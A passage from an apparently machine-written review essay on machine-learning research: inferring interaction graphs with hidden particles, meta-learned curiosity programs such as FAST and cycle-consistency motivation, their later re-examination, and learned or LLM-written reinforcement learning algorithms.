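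The program adds a node to the graph and looks for a path for it that explains how the visible particles move. Searching over the whole path would be too hard, so it searches only for the initial position and velocity and uses the learned model to compute the rest. Small changes at the start can cause large ones later, and gradient descent alone gets stuck, so the program also keeps trying random starting states.

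The mean squared error for the hidden particle was $1.09 \times 10^{-3}$. A model that used one edge type for all pairs had an error of $1.64 \times 10^{-3}$ when predicting ten steps ahead, even though it was given all five particles. But Alet and colleagues had trained the dynamics model for this test with the true edges. The test therefore shows that a good model of springs can locate a missing particle, but not whether a model trained without the true edges would be good enough to do so.

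In *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out this dependence on true edges and remove it. Their system makes a first guess at the hidden paths, infers a graph with Kipf's method, uses the graph to improve the paths, and repeats. With five visible particles and one hidden particle on springs, it labeled 98.4% of the edges between visible and hidden particles correctly. With five hidden, accuracy fell to 75.9%. For charged particles, accuracy was 71.1% with one hidden particle and 54.7% with five, which is close to guessing. However, during training the system needs the complete paths of the particles that will later be hidden, and it did much worse without them.

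### The reviewers and the question of real data

The reviews published by NeurIPS (2019) show that the paper was narrowly accepted. One reviewer called the experiments "quite underwhelming" because they used only synthetic data designed for this kind of model. Another found the paper hard to understand and the section on unseen particles confusing. A third was more favorable and considered it a good next step. In the final decision from NeurIPS (2019), the meta-reviewer called the paper "quite borderline", said its gains over Kipf's method were small and in some cases nonexistent, and asked for a measured comparison of speed with the 2018 algorithm.

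The first reviewer had also taken batching for a standard trick. The authors replied that it was possible only because of the modular approach, since gradient-based meta-learning changes the weights for each task. The reviewer accepted this and admitted having missed its implications. The published paper claims only that *most* gradient-based methods can't batch this way, and it names an exception.

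The complaint about the NeurIPS paper's synthetic data is fair, and Kipf and colleagues had already tested their method on real data. It beat a fully connected graph at long-term prediction on recorded walking and did about as well as one on basketball plays.

Kaelbling's group had reported results with graphs on real data the year before, in the workshop paper *Modular meta-learning in abstract graph networks for combinatorial generalization* (Alet, Bauza and colleagues, 2018). They used 250 recorded pushes of each of 250 objects. They represented each object as a wheel, with a central node, a ring of outer nodes and another node for the pusher. The search picks whichever modules best predict how the object moves. There is no correct graph to recover, because the nodes don't stand for known parts of the object.

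After 50 pushes of a new object built from familiar parts, the graph method had an error of 0.06, on a scale where predicting no movement scores 1. The 2018 attention scheme scored 0.08, and one network trained on all the objects together scored 0.14. Noise sets an estimated minimum error of 0.04 for any model. On 11 shapes unlike those in training, the graph method scored 0.25, the attention scheme 0.30 and the single network 0.34, so graphs helped a little with unfamiliar objects. The attention scheme had only tied with MAML on unfamiliar objects in the earlier experiment, but the workshop paper doesn't compare the graph method with MAML. Another version, which picked the modules from a photograph showing where an object had extra weights, reached an error of 0.05 on objects made of familiar parts without any pushes.

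### Joint inference after 2019

Later work supports inferring edges together more than it supports annealing. In *Collective relational inference for learning heterogeneous interactions*, Han, Fink and Kammer (2024) compute probabilities for every combination of edges into a node. With five particles and two edge types, each node has $2^4$ combinations. Their method labeled charged particles more accurately than the 2019 search and matched its 99.9% accuracy on springs. They left the search out of their main benchmark because it was too slow.

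The method still treats edges into different nodes separately, so it could not rule out the impossible pair in the example of A and B. Its success suggests that most of the benefit comes from considering the influences on each particle together, which the proposal function also does. Han and colleagues also trained on five particles joined by springs and tested on ten, which is closer to a test of combinatorial generalization. Their method's accuracy stayed above 99%, while the best method they compared it with reached about 70%.

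In *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider heuristic search over discrete graphs infeasible for large systems. They instead give every possible edge an adjustable strength and find the strengths by gradient descent, which recovered simulated networks of 100 nodes almost perfectly. Their task is easier in one respect, because all the trajectories in a data set share one graph, while the 2019 method has to find a new graph for each scene.

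Real data remain a problem for this line of research because usually nobody knows the true graph. Researchers can then score only the predictions, which can be good even when the graph is wrong. Sun and colleagues found that one forecasting model had the lowest root-mean-square error on a simulated gene network, although it ranked the true edges no better than chance. In *Online Relational Inference for Evolving Multi-agent Interacting Systems* (2024), Kipf's method labeled only 52% of the relations between charged particles correctly but predicted their paths better than a method that labeled the relations far more accurately. When Gong and colleagues hid an arm or a leg in recordings of people walking, their system predicted the visible joints better than Kipf's method did, but they had no true graph to check the inferred connections against.

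Applied researchers have used Kipf's method with the same limitation. *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (2026) builds on it to study blood flow in the heart. *Carba-NAD binding activates SIR2 by reshaping conformational plasticity* uses it to trace how distant parts of a simulated protein affect each other.

Learned laws of motion can also be reused with a new graph without annealing. Sun and colleagues trained their model on one simulated network of ten neurons, froze what it had learned about the neurons, and fitted only the connections of a differently organized network. The reused model scored 1.00 on a measure of edge recovery where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for training from scratch.

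## Searching for curiosity algorithms written as programs

The first two joint papers start from recorded data, such as pushes of an object or the paths of particles. A reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own data, and it can't learn from a reward it never reaches. In deep sea, a test environment from Google DeepMind, the agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. A treasure worth 1 point lies in the bottom right corner, and each move to the right carries a tiny penalty. With ten rows, an agent that moves at random reaches the treasure about once in a thousand attempts. Until it does, the penalties are its only feedback, so it learns to go left.

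Researchers often deal with this by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself, for example for reaching unfamiliar states. Random network distillation (RND), a hand-designed method from 2018, uses two neural networks that both take in the agent's new state. One network, $f$, has random weights that never change. The other, $g$, trains to reproduce the output of $f$, and the distance between the two outputs is the intrinsic reward:

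$$i_t = \| g(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \|$$

Suppose each network outputs a single number, and in one room $f$ gives 3 and $g$ gives 1. The first visit earns a reward of 2. Training then adjusts the weights of $g$, which act as a memory of where the agent has been. After several visits, training has raised the output of $g$ to 2.8 and the room earns only 0.2, so the agent does better by going somewhere new.

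### An outer search and an inner learner

In the curiosity paper, Alet and colleagues set out to have a computer invent methods like RND. Their inner loop is an ordinary agent that learns with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent never sees the environment's reward $r_t$. A curiosity program $\mathcal{C}$ receives that reward, along with the agent's states and actions, and passes on a substitute reward $\hat{r}_t$, which PPO tries to maximize. The outer loop searches for the program that leads to the most real reward over the agent's lifetime of $T$ steps, averaged over environments $\mathcal{E}$:

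$$\max_{\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}} \left[ \mathbb{E} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \right] \right]$$

A lifetime usually covers many episodes, so a program can make the agent explore at first, as long as what the agent finds leads to more reward later.

Alet and colleagues hypothesize that evolution found curiosity in a similar way. Natural selection would be the outer loop and an animal's own learning the inner loop. Curiosity would survive because exploring early in life leads an animal to experiences that help it later. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis. It may have been a late addition to the framing, since the abstract submitted for review opens instead with the point that optimal exploration requires too much computation. Kaelbling had doubted that engineers could re-run evolution in the robot factory within our lifetimes. This search is feasible because it looks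 for only one part of the agent and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm as people wrote it.

### A language for curiosity

The group wrote a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem. Each program is a graph of up to seven operations. Some operations do arithmetic or measure distances. Others store recent inputs in a buffer, look up the nearest stored example, or run a neural network. If a program defines a loss, gradient descent adjusts its networks after every step, as in RND.

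Every input and output has a type, and the main types are real numbers, states, actions and features (lists of 32 numbers that hold intermediate results). The form of states and actions depends on the environment. If a program needs a network from states to features, the system builds a convolutional network when the states are images and a fully connected one when they are joint angles. The loss for predicting an action also depends on whether the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions or sets continuous motor forces.

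Trained weights can't transfer between environments this different, but a curiosity program can, because it carries over only the instructions for building and training a network. The weights are randomly initialized in each environment. Alet and colleagues describe modular meta-learning as a restricted dual of this approach, because it keeps the trained weights and searches for a new arrangement of modules.

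The language can express RND and two other published algorithms, one based on predicting features of the next state and the other on disagreement among several networks. It leaves out whole families of methods, including those that count visits, set goals for the agent or reward it for learning progress.

### Searching 52,000 programs

Many programs that fit the language are useless or redundant, and the group removed some without running them in any environment. To find duplicates, it ran two programs with the same random seed on the same made-up data for tens of steps and compared their outputs. It also discarded programs whose loss a network could minimize without looking at the data. For example, a network can minimize the squared size of its output by always returning zero. This left about 52,000 programs.

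Testing them all in the hardest environments would have taken decades of GPU time, so the search began in a small image-based grid world, where a lifetime lasts 2,500 steps. The score there was the number of different cells the agent visited, with no other reward involved. Three measures kept the cost down:

- A simple predictor estimated each program's score from how often it used each operation, by averaging the ten most similar programs already tested. The correlation with the true scores was only 0.54.
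- The search ran the program with the best prediction 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It stopped after 26,000 programs, because earlier results suggested that this half would contain 88% of the top 1%.
- It abandoned a program partway through if its learning curve fell clearly below those of the best 625 so far.

The whole search took 13 GPU-days, on 32 GPUs over ten hours. Only about 0.5% of the programs explored significantly better than the rest.

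### The two discoveries

Of the best 16 programs, 13 were variants of one algorithm, which the group named FAST (Fast Action-Space Transition). It uses five operations and one network, $\hat{\pi}$, which trains to predict the agent's action from the state. Since the program can't look inside the agent, $\hat{\pi}$ gradually becomes an imitation of the agent's policy. The intrinsic reward is the difference between the network's outputs for two consecutive states:

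$$i_t = \| \hat{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{\pi}(s_t) \|$$

Suppose the network scores the moves "forward", "left" and "right" as (2, 0, 0) in an open corridor and (0, 2, 1) in front of a wall. Moving from the corridor to the wall earns a reward of 3, while moving between two stretches of corridor with the same scores earns nothing. So FAST rewards the agent for reaching places where it tends to behave differently, whether or not it changes its action. Alet and colleagues suspect that nobody had proposed FAST before because it looked too simple to work.

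The other three programs were variants of a convoluted algorithm that the group struggled to understand until a colleague offered an idea that explained it. They named it cycle-consistency intrinsic motivation. A fixed random network turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network learns to project this list one step forward, and a third learns to undo the projection. The intrinsic reward measures how much the results of going forward and back differ between two consecutive states. It is large when the agent has moved to a very different state, or when the networks haven't yet learned that part of the environment.

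An agent with a real task also has to stop exploring at some point. A separate search over 2,500 short formulas, run on the game lunar lander, chose how to combine the intrinsic reward $i$ with the real reward $r$:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{(1 + i - t/T)\,i + (t/T)\,r}{1 + i}$$

With $i = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, this gives 0.10 at the start of the agent's life, all of it from curiosity, and 0.92 at the end, nearly all of it from the real reward. The shift depends on $i$ being small. With $i = 3$, the final value is 2.5, and 2.25 of that still comes from curiosity.

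### How well the programs transferred

The group tested the best 2,000 programs from the grid world in two new environments, lunar lander and acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Both use lists of numbers instead of images, and their lifetimes are 37,500 and 50,000 steps, respectively. More than 90% of the programs with clearly good scores in the grid world also did well in the new environments.

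The top 16 programs were then tested on two simulated robots, a four-legged ant and a one-legged hopper, with continuous actions and lifetimes of 500,000 steps. The table gives the mean reward per episode as a range, from one standard deviation below the mean to one above.

| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| 16 discovered programs | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
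| 3 published algorithms | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The discovered programs clearly beat the weak baselines, even though the search had never involved a robot. They did not beat the published algorithms, whose ranges overlap with theirs and have slightly higher midpoints in both environments. Alet and colleagues report an advantage over published work only in the grid world and acrobot. The grid-world advantage is partly a selection effect, because the search had picked these programs out of 26,000 for their scores there. Each program had only two trials on acrobot, where performance clusters around two levels, so the average is noisy. Lunar lander isn't an independent test either, because the group had tuned the combiner on it.

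MIT News' *Automating the search for entirely new “curiosity” algorithms* went further, saying under its headline that the new algorithms adapt to radically different environments "better than algorithms designed by humans". The body of the article more accurately says "as well as, or better than". It also mentions that the researchers picked the operations after studying existing curiosity algorithms, so the search recombined human ideas instead of starting from scratch.

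### A re-examination in 2024

Ziki (2024), in *Exploring Meta-learned Curiosity Algorithms* for the ICLR Blogposts track, retested both discoveries against plain PPO, RND and a simplified version of BYOL-Explore, a newer hand-designed method. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with 30 random seeds per algorithm, in an empty grid world with a goal to find and in deep sea with ten rows. Ziki left out the group's reward combiner and instead added a weighted intrinsic reward to the environment's reward.

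In the grid world, both algorithms did about as well as the hand-designed ones, though the confidence intervals of all the methods, including plain PPO, overlapped. The best FAST agents covered more of the map than those using RND. In deep sea, both algorithms did worse than RND and BYOL-Explore, and the cycle-consistency algorithm did about as well as PPO.

Ziki's main explanation is that the intrinsic rewards of both algorithms rose during training, whereas RND's should shrink as places become familiar. FAST has no obvious way to shrink its rewards, because they aren't prediction errors and imitating the policy better doesn't make neighboring states look more alike. Ziki also expected FAST to struggle where a good policy takes similar actions in the states it visits. Deep sea seems to be such a case, because the best policy there is to go right every time.

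Alet and colleagues suggested to Ziki a simpler version of the cycle-consistency algorithm that uses the networks' prediction errors as the reward. Its rewards did fall, and it performed about as well as the hand-designed methods in deep sea. This supports Ziki's explanation, but one network's loss kept increasing in the original version, and Ziki acknowledged that the code might contain a bug. Alet and colleagues' combiner could have behaved differently, but Ziki doubted it would help because the intrinsic rewards were not small enough for it to phase them out.

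### Learned weights that transfer

The group argued for programs because methods that transfer weights had generalized only between very similar tasks. This is still true of some later work. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) trained a recurrent network to give intrinsic rewards to a simulated robot arm. When only the positions of objects and goals varied, agents with 4,000 steps to learn succeeded more often with these rewards than with detailed hand-designed ones. However, all the tasks had the same 39 inputs and 4 outputs.

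Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) overcame this restriction at Google DeepMind with DiscoRL, which learns the whole update rule, the part of a reinforcement learning algorithm that turns experience into changes to the agent. The rule is a neural network that takes in the agent's rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent to move toward, including targets for extra predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. Many agents learn with the same rule in different environments, and gradient descent adjusts the rule so that they earn more reward. Oh and colleagues trained one version on 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, on those games and two other collections of environments. The rules worked in unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

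So a learner doesn't need readable code to transfer this widely. DiscoRL's weights can transfer because they operate on quantities that every agent has, such as rewards and action probabilities, rather than on pixels or joint angles. Each new agent trains its own network to handle its observations. Curiosity programs divide the work in the same way. In 2020, Alet and colleagues objected that an earlier learned loss function couldn't take in states, which they considered critical for exploration. DiscoRL's rule can get information about states through the agent's predictions.

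According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, training Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's TPU cores 60 hours. The curiosity search took 13 GPU-days, which is far less compute, even though the hardware isn't directly comparable.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on Atari, Procgen and Crafter, though Crafter was the only one of the three not used to train the rule. Gaspard's tests, which used small agents and included two environments from the curiosity paper, were less favorable. Disco103 scored −97 on acrobot and 94 on lunar lander, while DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, scored −82 and 188. Disco103 scored higher than DQN on two Atari games that agents played by reading the console's memory, with 874 against 409 on Qbert and 441 against 389 on Seaquest. Gaspard also trained a new rule on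 just 16 randomly generated games. On all six human-designed games, agents trained with this rule did better than agents trained with an untrained rule, but worse than DQN.

### Programs written by language models

Researchers have also used program search to find the learning algorithm itself. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* starts from algorithms such as DQN and randomly changes their loss functions. The search needed 20,000 to 50,000 changes to find good ones. A language model proposes more sensible changes, so a search that uses one may need to test only tens of programs.

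Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of transfer directly in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They learned parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm as neural networks, converted some of these networks into formulas, and had a language model write the same parts as code. For the part of PPO that discourages large changes in policy, the language model's code did worst in the training environments and best in new ones. Converting a network into a formula rarely helped, which counts against the idea that symbolic form by itself makes an algorithm general. The researchers attribute the code's success largely to its similarity to PPO, its starting point. When they asked for an optimizer with many unfamiliar inputs, the language model failed badly and neural networks did much better.

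A search can also move away from familiar algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete update rules, but barred them from using the central mechanisms of standard rules, such as learning from estimates of future reward. After further tuning, the best rules were competitive with PPO and DQN. Testing each candidate took 25 full training runs across five environments, including acrobot and lunar lander.

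Strong results in the environments used for the search are weak evidence that an algorithm will transfer to others. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that hides the test problems until an AI agent has finished its algorithm. The algorithms often did worse on the hidden problems than on the ones the agent had worked with.

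In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise working algorithms for one task at a time, which improved average scores on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The size of the gains depended heavily on the starting code. On nine walking and running tasks, the median gain was 20% over the team's own implementation but under 3% over stronger public code.

Li and colleagues then ran four of the evolved programs on eight new tasks. Three improved on the standard algorithm in six or seven of the tasks, and the fourth in only two. That program changed its behavior after fixed numbers of steps, whereas programs that measured time as a fraction of the whole training run, $t/T$, adapted to any length. The 2020 reward combiner already measured time this way, so the group could tune it on lunar lander and use it unchanged in lifetimes more than ten times as long.
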